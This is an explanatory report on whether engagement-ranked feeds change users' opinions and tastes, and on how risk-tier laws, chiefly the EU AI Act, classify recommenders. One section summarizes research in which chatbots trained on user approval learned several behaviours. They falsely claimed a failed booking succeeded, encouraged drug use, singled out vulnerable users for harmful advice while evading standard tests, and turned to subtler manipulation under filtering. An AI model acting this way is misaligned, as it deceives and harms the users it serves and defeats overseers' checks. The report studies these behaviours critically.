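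### Platforms that look further ahead on purpose

Other recommenders are designed with a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper already cited work by YouTube and Meta on reinforcement learning, and several newer papers describe live tests.

- **Kuaishou** trained a system on the long-term value of the relationship between each viewer and each creator. In late 2024 it used this system for 20 percent of the users of its short-video feed. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), average watch time rose by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. The paper equates a gain of that size with millions of additional active users, though 0.02 percent of 400 million is only 80,000.
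- **A video-streaming platform** compared reinforcement learning with a system that looked one step ahead, in a test on 40 million users. *RecoMind* (2025) reports that people watched 8.85 percent more videos. The number of "long" watches, meaning at least ten seconds, rose by 15.81 percent. This system looked ahead only to the end of a session.
- **Pinterest** trained a system to predict whether people would return to items they had saved. A two-month test in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, raised clicks on such return visits by 0.95 to 1.42 percent, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest tests a home feed that also gives a recommendation credit for what users do afterward.
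- **Spotify** has optimized parts of its recommendations for listening over months. *Impatient Bandits* describes a "stickiness" model that forecasts how strong a listener's habit with a particular item will become. The method assumes that recommendations satisfy people in the long run partly by helping them form such habits.

Spotify's example comes closest to Russell's argument, because the company wants its recommendations to change what listeners do. But listeners may welcome a new habit, and returning regularly to something they already like isn't the same as acquiring a new taste.

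Companies choose what to publish, so this list is surely incomplete, and a platform's absence from it proves nothing. The published gains in engagement and retention also could have come from a system becoming better at finding things people already liked, strengthening their habits, or changing their tastes.

### Chatbots trained to please their users

Researchers outside the companies can't retrain a commercial feed, but they can train a small chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe and rewarded it for approval from users. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation positively or negatively.

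Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a simulated user, but its booking tool failed. Users reacted badly when told this, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist to simulated users tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and learned to encourage them because they liked hearing it.

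Real users of a therapy chatbot would not all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a group in which only 2 percent of users did. The chatbot learned to identify these users from clues in their background and gave them bad advice, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language found no difference between this chatbot and the original. Similar harm would be hard to find in a feed too, because most comparisons of feeds report averages.

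Safeguards worked poorly. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data helped little, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of it. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but it sometimes produced subtler manipulation. For example, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its failures and instead talked users out of the trip.

Most of these behaviours exploited weaknesses users already had, rather than changing what users wanted. The setting closest to Russell's argument involved users undecided about a risky step such as trying cigarettes. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and more users went ahead. It was therefore influencing what people did in order to get better ratings afterward. But the researchers call this setup unrealistic, because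 they had decided in advance that users would enjoy the harmful choice.

Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, and the chatbots didn't become much more harmful. They blame unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they haven't shown this. They also didn't use real users, partly for ethical reasons. A chatbot can write whatever pleases a particular person, while a recommender has to choose among existing posts. The study is good evidence that systems trained on users' reactions can learn to exploit those users, but weaker evidence that a feed would learn to change them.

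### How to find out

Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of exploitation suggests looking in real feeds for recommendations that make sense only because of their effect on the user's later tastes. These were easy to see in their simulation, where the recommender spent a quarter of the session on posts it could predict the user would ignore. An auditor with access to a platform's logs could search for similar recommendations, although recommenders also show posts that users will probably ignore for an innocent reason, to discover interests they have missed.

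An experiment that randomly assigned users to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender for several months, then gave everyone the same varied feed for a few weeks, would give a clearer answer. Researchers would compare what the two groups clicked on and what they said they liked. They would also need to follow up with people who had quit, because otherwise a change in who stayed could look like a change in tastes.

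If the long-horizon group's tastes had moved toward whatever earns the most engagement, this would be strong evidence that the recommender had learned to change its users' tastes to increase engagement. If the two groups had the same tastes, the extra engagement must have come from something else, such as better-chosen posts or stronger habits. The result would apply only to horizons like the one tested. A recommender trained to maximize engagement over a single session could pass, while one trained to maximize it over months might not, so companies would also have to disclose the longest horizon in any measure they use to train or select their systems.

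Companies already run the first part of this experiment for their own purposes. RecoMind's test compared a myopic recommender with a longer-sighted one on 40 million people. The remaining part would be to show both groups the same feed for a while and ask them questions.

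## Have deployed feeds changed what people believe and like?

Several research teams have changed people's feeds and then surveyed them, although none compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one. The teams measured different things, because a feed could change a person's opinions, habits or tastes. For example, a cyclist who watches bicycle repair videos on an app for a year might come to support more bike lanes (a new opinion), open the app every night (a new habit), or enjoy crash compilations that used to be off-putting (a new taste).

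Russell's argument is mainly about tastes. A recommender benefits if its users come to enjoy whatever it can easily supply, and training might reward this kind of auto-induced distributional shift. Changes in users' opinions also matter to society, whether or not they bring the platform more clicks.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence on opinions comes from X, which in 2023 let people choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a reverse-chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them one of the two feeds, and paid them to stick with it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76 percent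 had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

| Participants who | Kept the chronological feed | Switched the algorithm on | Kept the algorithmic feed | Switched the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
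| had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| followed at least one conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions, enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02, too little to distinguish from zero. A shift of 0.12 back toward liberal positions would have shown up clearly, because three times as many people had started with the algorithm on as with it off.

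Seven weeks of X's algorithm changed what some people thought about the news, but neither switch had a detectable effect on well-being, party identification, or affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other).

The change also went in one direction. Republicans and independents became more conservative while Democrats hardly moved, whereas Russell expected feeds to push people toward whichever extreme they already leaned to. The mix of posts may explain this, since conservative posts made up 17 percent of the algorithmic feed and 15 percent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts differed by only 1 point. The algorithmic feed also had fewer posts from news organizations (11 percent, compared with 27 percent in the chronological feed) and more from political activists (27 percent, compared with 22 percent).

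Elon Musk had bought the company the year before, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on an owner's preferences. But they cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he took over. Ranking by engagement could produce the effect without anyone planning it if conservative activists drew more reactions.

### Why switching off might not undo switching on

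Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. The algorithm shows a user posts by an activist who is new to them, and the user follows that activist, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed as well. A person who turns the algorithm off after several years therefore still follows many of the accounts they found through it.

To check this, the researchers looked at participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, including those of people assigned the algorithm. Among people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm for the seven weeks ended up with 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched. Among people who started with the algorithm, switching it off made no significant difference to whom they followed.

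The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it on had earlier chosen to avoid it, and they were older, better educated and heavier users of X than the other participants. Adjusting for those differences changed the results little, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain both people's choice of feed and their reaction to a new one.

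Followed accounts also can't explain the whole effect, because switching the algorithm on led about 4 more people in 100 to follow at least one conservative account, but about 7 in 100 to lose a positive view of Zelensky. Some of the effect may persist simply because people don't change their minds back when the posts that persuaded them stop coming.

### The null results from Facebook and Instagram

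The experiments with chronological feeds that academics and Meta ran during the 2020 US election also measured political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues recount that the switch changed the political content people saw but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. In related experiments, reducing reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on attitudes either. These large, careful studies made it harder to argue that feeds drive political division.

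But the participants had already been using ranked feeds for years. A researcher on the X study told PsyPost (2026) that earlier work "had only tested one direction". The X study also found no effect from switching the algorithm off, although it did find one from switching it on. The Meta results therefore show that a few months without ranking do little to long-time users' opinions, but not what years of ranking had already done to those opinions.

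They also aren't evidence that Facebook's ranking had an effect. Nobody has published an experiment that switched the algorithm on for Facebook users who had avoided it. X is unusually political, and Facebook users probably know many of the accounts they follow from outside the platform, so Facebook's algorithm may have less influence than X's over whom people follow. In the Bluesky experiment, eight weeks with an engagement-based feed made no detectable difference to how extreme participants' views were, which is another reason for caution.

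Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their explanation in experiments where researchers paid people to leave Facebook, which removed the accounts they followed too. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that result narrowly failed the strict test the researchers had set in advance. These experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking, because leaving Facebook also removes friends' posts, arguments in the comments and many hours of use.

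If the explanation is right, an off switch does less for long-time users than it seems to, because it changes the order of the posts they see but leaves them following the accounts they added while the ranking was on.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two whole feeds changes many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one element of the feed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025).

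Their browser extension reordered X's algorithmic feed as participants opened it. A language model checked every political post for eight warning signs, including support for undemocratic practices, animosity toward the other party and opposition to working with it. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about 11 percent of what participants normally saw. The experiment lasted ten days in summer 2024, and the extension did not change feeds for the first three. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds, so they saw 91 percent fewer than a control group. For others, it added hostile posts that agreed with their politics, so they saw 23 percent more.

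The 1,256 participants who finished rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals running from about 0.2 degrees to more than 4. Oddly, removing nearly all the hostile posts had no larger effect than adding a few. Perhaps the added posts were more conspicuous, or perhaps the similarity is due to chance.

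People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. That survey came a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted, or whether it would have kept growing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a longer experiment on several platforms, was designed to test whether such effects last.

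These results are hard to reconcile with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's algorithm had no effect on affective polarization. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, the share of political tweets that attacked the other side was about a fifth higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. That is close to the 23 percent increase in hostile content that made people feel colder toward the other side in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, although the two teams defined hostility differently. Timing may explain the discrepancy, because Piccardi and colleagues ran their study in the months before a presidential election. Another possible reason is that the algorithm also shows people more entertainment, which might offset some of the hostility.

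Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how much people used X or engaged with posts, and suggest that a platform could show fewer hostile posts with little loss of use or engagement. Their sample was too small to establish this. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 percent in the control group. That drop of more than a third was not statistically significant, whereas platform companies measure changes of a hundredth of a percent.

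A longer experiment did find that hiding toxic posts reduced engagement. McCrosky, Stalinski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide such posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. The posts they wrote were also less toxic, so what a feed shows can change how people behave. Ranking that promotes toxic posts could therefore lead people to write more of them, which it could then promote.

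### YouTube's suggestions and viewers' own choices

Someone who watches forty far-right videos in a month may have searched for some of them and accepted YouTube's suggestions for others. The viewing history alone doesn't show what that person would have watched without suggestions.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the two with automated accounts. They took histories of 120 videos from a panel of American computer users and had four bots watch the first 60 videos of each history, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions, one taking the first video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video, and one a random homepage video. The researchers did this for 125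 histories, 93 of which contained a lot of far-right content.

The bots that followed YouTube's suggestions generally watched less partisan videos than the real people did. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, and the suggestions didn't become more extreme the longer a bot followed them. In another test, bots with far-right histories switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

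This is strong evidence against the popular claim that YouTube leads ordinary viewers step by step to extremism, at least since 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content. Nobody can rerun the test on the earlier algorithm. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and imitated only desktop users.

Bots also can't develop new tastes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' method measures what YouTube's suggestions add to the preferences people already have, not where those preferences came from. If suggestions in 2018 gave someone an appetite for conspiracy videos, and by 2022 that person was searching for them every day, the method would attribute all those searches to the person's own preferences.

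For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and stocked it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next one from four real YouTube recommendations. Some participants always got two from each side of the debate. Others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't. Across four experiments, the researchers recruited 8,883 people, who watched for an average of 23 minutes.

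The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos than from balanced lists, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer liberal videos. The shift was largely due to which videos the lists offered, since people picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points. In one experiment, slanted lists also made moderates who started with a liberal video stay 7 minutes longer. In another, they made moderates who started with a conservative video leave 5 minutes sooner.

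Opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted lists produced only two detectable shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same minimum wage experiment. In the fourth experiment, which showed people a fixed series of videos, a series that became steadily more extreme had no more effect on their views than one that didn't. The experiments could detect effects as small as about 0.02 to 0.04, and they did show that a moderate's views could depend on whether the first video was liberal or conservative.

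Liu and colleagues conclude that short exposure to slanted recommendations doesn't radicalize most people, but they don't rule out effects that build up over months, or large effects on a small group. The recommendations weren't personalized, so the study didn't test a system that learns what works on each viewer. One session with unfamiliar software is a much weaker treatment than seven weeks with an ordinary X feed, which may be why the two studies disagree.

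### A random feed in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) had a platform's cooperation and a far larger sample. For a month, an Indian app similar to TikTok, which Kalra gives the pseudonym TipTop, replaced the personalized feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts. Another 6 million users kept the usual feed, which the app optimized for time spent. Kalra focused on toxic political posts, meaning abusive ones that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority.

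People with the random feed saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts, but they also spent 35 percent less time on the app. People who had previously seen the most toxic posts now saw about half as many as similar people in the control group, but those who had seen very few now saw about 13 a month instead of 10. Personalization had therefore been showing some users more toxic posts than a random feed would, and others fewer.

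Users with the random feed shared 20 percent fewer toxic posts overall but were 18 percent more likely to share one they saw. Kalra's explanation is that people's tastes are fairly fixed, so users who like such posts look for them when the algorithm stops supplying them. The users most affected by the change also spent more time on other apps. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups and was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points.

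On TipTop, too, the attitudes of people who lost the algorithm didn't change. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation for the lack of change on X, that people kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them, can't apply here because TipTop users rarely follow one another. Either TipTop's algorithm had never changed many opinions, or the changes it made can outlast a month without it.

The rise in the sharing rate is some evidence against the idea that feeds quickly change people's tastes. If liking hateful posts depended on seeing them regularly, people who saw fewer should have become less inclined to share the ones they still saw. But a month may be too short for a taste to fade, and most users had formed theirs while using the personalized feed. Kalra's calculations can't show whether feeds change tastes, because they treat each user's preferences as fixed.

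### New tastes or newly discovered ones

None of these experiments measured whether people's tastes had changed in a way that made them easier to satisfy. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions, and McCrosky, Stalinski and colleagues found changes in habits. The accounts people followed on X are closer to a measure of taste, since following someone is a choice about what to see later. But people who followed a conservative activist after seven weeks with the algorithm might have done so earlier if they had known about the account.

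*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify in which more personalized recommendations raised engagement, narrowed the range of what each person played and made different people's listening less alike. The recommendations also affected what people looked for on their own. That could be a change in taste, but it could also be a new habit or the discovery of something the listener would always have liked.

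Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that a short-video platform's campaign to get people to bed increased their use of the platform. In the experiment, the platform raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week. Viewers who got the campaign used the platform 14.75 percent more late at night and 2.18 percent more overall than those who didn't, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

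Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some viewers liked celebrities. It seldom showed them celebrity videos, so they had few chances to correct that estimate. The campaign gave them those chances, and the recommender then kept showing them more celebrity videos. On this account, the campaign changed the recommender's estimate of the viewers' tastes but not the tastes themselves. In the platform's records, this would look much like a recommender making its users like celebrities more.

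Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) write in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* that complete evidence of a feedback loop would have to show that what people engage with affects what they see, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. Studies had found each of these effects in some setting, and the effects were usually small. But as of 2023, Stray et al. knew of no study that had measured all three consistently on a real recommender.

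The X experiment has since provided evidence of part of the loop. The algorithm changed people's opinions and whom they followed, and the new follows changed their later feeds. Engagement also rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched the algorithm on. But posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and these more popular posts could have raised engagement even if the people reading them hadn't changed. To show that changing people raised engagement, researchers would have to find that people engaged more with the same posts after they had changed.

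Stray, Thorburn and Bengani also warn that a small average effect could hide a large effect on a few people, or a slow one that builds over years. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that such effects exist. On present evidence, feeds can change some opinions and habits, usually modestly. No one has tested whether they make people's tastes easier to satisfy.

### An experiment on tastes

Researchers could test this with people opening their first account on a video app. Before seeing a feed, everyone would watch and rate 200 short videos, ten on each of 20 subjects. This would give people a fair trial of each subject, so if they came to like one later, it would be less likely that they had simply discovered a taste they already had. Half would then get the app's engagement-based ranking for six months, and the rest would get a feed that drew evenly on all 20 subjects. At the end, everyone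 would rate a second set of new videos on the same subjects.

The cyclist's ratings of crash compilations, out of 10, would then show what had happened. The numbers are invented.

| What the feed did | First rating | Rating after six months | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered an existing taste | 8 | 8 | The feed shows more crashes |
| Created a new taste | 3 | 8 | The feed shows more crashes |
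| Created a habit | 3 | 3 | The cyclist opens the app every night |

People's tastes also change for other reasons, such as age, fashion and friends, so only differences between the two groups would be evidence of the feed's effect. The preferences of the group with the even feed would be a real version of the "natural" preferences that Carroll and colleagues had to simulate.

To find out whether any new tastes made people easier to satisfy, the researchers would show both groups the same list of videos that the engagement-based ranking tends to promote. Suppose people who had used that ranking finished 40 percent of them and the others 30 percent. Since the videos are the same, the extra 10 points couldn't have come from better recommendations. The researchers would repeat the test some months later, after both groups had used the even feed, to see whether a new taste lasts without the ranking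 that produced it.

A positive result would still not show that training had taught the recommender to change people. To test that, the researchers would need to add a group with a long-horizon recommender.

The experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the shift in opinion on X. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 6,300 per group. If the ranking affected only 2 percent of users, detecting even an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on them would take about 8,700 per group, and researchers would need to know in advance which users to look at. Many people would quit the even feed, as they did the random one in India, so the researchers would have to pay them to return for the final tests.

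Liu and colleagues had trouble finding enough people for sessions of less than half an hour, so outside researchers would struggle to run a study like this for six months. A platform could do it more easily. TipTop changed the feeds of 2 million people, 1 percent of its users, for Kalra's experiment.

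## Where risk-tier laws place a recommender system

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts systems into four classes: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. An engagement-ranked feed is an AI system under the Act because the definition covers software that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions or recommendations. The feed's class depends mainly on what the company intends it for. The company must settle that class before releasing the feed, but researchers would need months to find out whether the feed changes its users' tastes.

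### The bans on manipulation

Two of the Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, could reach a feed. The manipulation ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
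- People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The vulnerability ban in Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits weaknesses due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, materially distorts that person's behaviour, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require the system to use any particular technique.

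Both final bans are wider than those in the early draft that the Future of Life Institute criticized, because they aren't limited to physical and psychological harm. They can also apply even if a company didn't intend any harm.

A feed that had learned to shift its users' tastes, as Russell fears, might still fall outside the manipulation ban. Someone would have to show that its technique was purposefully manipulative, which is hard to say of sorting visible posts by predicted clicks. The harm threshold is probably a bigger obstacle. Experiments on X found changes in people's opinions and in their warmth toward the other party, but these changes don't look like significant harm to any one person.

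The vulnerability ban fits some cases better. Suppose a feed keeps showing a teenager pictures of idealized bodies, as Lerman describes, and the teenager develops an eating disorder. Age is one of the listed vulnerabilities, an eating disorder is a significant harm, and the Act's preamble includes harms that build up over time. A regulator would still need evidence that the ranking, and not just the app as a whole, made the disorder likely.

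The European Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. Nannini quotes a commentary by the researcher Kris Shrishak, who interprets them to mean that opaque recommender systems could fall within the bans, while personalized recommendations based on transparent algorithms and user controls count as lawful persuasion. Transparency and user controls would be a poor test of what a feed optimizes, because a company could publish its weights, add a "not interested" button and still rank posts by how hard they are to stop watching.

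### The listed uses

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, which doesn't apply to feeds, or because its use appears in Annex III. The annex lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive and call a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls within a listed use. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that these guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow them.

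Recommending entertainment isn't on the list. The nearest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. In the Commission's view, this includes software that targets political advertisements and apps that ask about your opinions and recommend a party. The Commission looks at a system's purpose and calls its actual result "immaterial", so a voting quiz can be high-risk even if it changes nobody's mind. A feed that changes people's politics is not high-risk if the company only meant to keep them scrolling. The experiment on X's algorithm, however convincing, would therefore not move X's feed into a higher class.

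### One ranker in six jobs

If a company sold one program that ranks any kind of item by predicted engagement, the program's class would depend on the customer, as the table shows. The entertainment app's class follows from its absence from Annex III, and the other five classes follow from similar examples in the Commission's draft.

| What the program ranks | For whom | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
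| Videos on an entertainment app | Viewers | No |
| Vacancies on a job board | Jobseekers, for their own use | No |
| Applicants on a job board | Recruiters | Yes |
| Job advertisements targeted at individuals on a social network | Users of the network | Yes |
| Practice exercises on a school platform | Pupils, as they learn | No |
| Course levels on a school platform | Staff who place pupils in classes | Yes |

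This makes sense where someone uses the ranking to make a decision that affects another person's future. An applicant ranked 400th may never get an interview, while a viewer who dislikes a video can skip it.

The distinction is harder to defend between two systems that both show vacancies to jobseekers. The Commission would exclude a tool that jobseekers use themselves, because they control it and employers don't. But it would include an employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers, partly because the suggestions affect which jobs they hear about. A popular job board affects that too. If it ranked vacancies by predicted clicks, it might promote glamorous jobs that few users could get, and users would miss more suitable ones.

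The Commission leaves out school software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises as pupils learn, because the software generally doesn't make final decisions about their education. But an exercise recommender that optimized time spent could keep a pupil on easy, pleasant questions all year without making such a decision.

### What the profiling rule does

The Act also has a rule about profiling, which people could easily take to cover every personalized feed. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests or likely behaviour, and engagement-based ranking does this.

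However, the rule only removes an exemption. A company whose system has a listed use can avoid the high-risk class if the system does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects unusual patterns in past decisions, or merely prepares for an assessment. Under Article 6(3), a system that profiles people can't use this exemption. Let L mean that the system has a listed use, P that it profiles people, and E that it meets at least one of the four conditions for exemption. Then, leaving aside the product-safety route,

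high-risk = L and (P or not E)

Under the EU AI Act, an entertainment feed is not high-risk because, although it profiles its users, recommending entertainment is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because it profiles people for a listed use, even if its maker calls the ranking preparatory.

Nannini argues that the rule creates a "profiling paradox". The Act borrows its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines the term broadly to give people rights over their data. The definition covers both a service that suggests books from your reading history and one that infers your politics from it. Once such a system operates in a sensitive area, he argues, it faces the same duties whether it helps people or manipulates them. A company might then prefer to show everyone the same thing, and large companies could absorb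 the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

Nannini's examples of helpful systems include a learning platform that notices a pupil struggling with mathematics and a job recommender that tells people about openings beyond their usual networks. Under the Commission's later draft, both could avoid the high-risk class, because the platform only supports learning and jobseekers use the recommender themselves. The paradox therefore seems narrower than Nannini suggests, but it remains. Under the draft, a system that assigns children to public schools by home address, available places and siblings' schools counts as profiling, so it can't be exempt, however routine its work is.

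Nannini wants courts to judge a system's risk by four factors: how far its recommendations determine the outcome, how easily people can reverse that outcome, whether they can understand the system's profile of them, and how much control they have. He applies the test to news feeds on large platforms and finds that the same software could deserve different risk ratings depending on whether users get a chronological option and topic controls.

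This has two legal problems. The Commission's draft treats the four conditions for exemption as exhaustive, with no separate assessment of how risky the system is. The exemption also matters only for listed uses, so the test would never apply to a news feed. Even if it did, none of the factors concerns the system's objective, so a feed that maximized viewing time would get the same rating as one that maximized predicted satisfaction if both offered the same explanations and controls.

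### Labels and general-purpose models

The Act's transparency duties mostly concern people who might not realize they are dealing with AI. Chatbots have to identify themselves as AI, for example, and people who publish deepfakes have to disclose that the content is artificial. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable form, and that those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. An AI-generated video in a feed should carry such a mark, but these duties don't require the platform to explain why it put the video first.

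The rules for general-purpose models cover models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model that only predicts whether someone will like, reply to or share a post doesn't qualify. If a platform built its ranker on a large language model, the rules could cover the language model, and its developer might have to assess "systemic" risks, which include harm to society as a whole. This is close to what critics of feeds worry about.

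But the trigger for those duties is a poor guide to a feed's influence. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that risk also depends on where people use a model, its design and the quality of its training. A small model that predicts clicks could influence hundreds of millions of people and stay far below the threshold. Ebers also doubts that anyone can measure systemic risk in the way the Act measures other risks, and a law about feeds would have the same problem.

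An ordinary entertainment feed therefore falls into the lowest risk class, along with spam filters. Its provider has to help its staff understand AI, but has hardly any other duties under the Act.

### The amendment that would have listed the largest feeds

In June 2023 the European Parliament included the Greens' proposal in its negotiating position on the Act. The proposal would have added to the high-risk list the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend their users' posts. Parliament cited the platforms' enormous audiences and their influence on online safety, public opinion and elections. Bertuzzi reports that the amendment was rejected in the negotiations over the final law.

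The Act doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that the EU's Digital Services Act already required the same platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommenders. Parliament's own text presented the new duties partly as a way to help platforms comply with that law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, follows similar reasoning. It leaves the risk class of large feeds unchanged, but puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcing the AI Act against AI systems built into very large platforms, with the assessments under the Digital Services Act as the starting point.

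Listing recommender systems as high-risk might also have achieved less than supporters hoped. High-risk systems have to meet standards for data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Commission's draft explains that these requirements are partly meant to make systems "perform accurately and as intended". A feed that predicts engagement accurately and maximizes it already meets that aim. The duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights would have been more useful, because it could have forced a company to examine its weights if a regulator had been willing to treat them as a source of risk.

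Bertuzzi pointed out in 2024 that recommenders might come back within the Act's scope through its provisions on self-employment. Many people make a living from their videos, and a platform's ranking determines how many viewers they get. The Commission's 2026 draft somewhat strengthens this argument. It covers freelancers wherever AI systems "mediate or condition their access to work opportunities", and it treats platforms as high-risk if they rank self-employed service providers for consumers.

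However, a viewer choosing a cooking video isn't hiring the cook, and the platform intends its feed to entertain. Under the draft, software that ranks contract bids isn't high-risk merely because some bidders are self-employed, unless it ends up selecting or excluding the people rather than their proposals. By analogy, platforms could argue that they rank posts and not creators, while a creator whose videos had vanished from the feed could reply that the result was the same. If the creators won, the duties would presumably focus on how the feed treated people who earn money from it, and only incidentally on its effects on viewers.

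Even listed systems don't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

Systems already on the market by the new date remain exempt after it until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether new ranking weights would count as a significant change. When Facebook cut the weight on reshares, for example, it changed only a number in the formula. If a job board could make such a change and stay exempt, it could completely alter its system's objective without having to meet the requirements.

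### Brazil and Canada

Legislators in Canada and Brazil also considered adding recommenders to their lists, and they drew the boundary differently.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act originally left the definition of "high-impact" systems to later regulations. In 2023 the government proposed writing seven classes into the bill. One covered AI used to moderate content on online platforms, including search engines and social media, or to show some of it more prominently. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

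In Brazil, a 2024 draft of the Senate's AI bill listed large-scale automated content recommendation by internet companies as high-risk when it aimed to maximize time spent and engagement. The Senate passed the bill that December without this item, and the approved text left AI that moderates or recommends online content to separate legislation.

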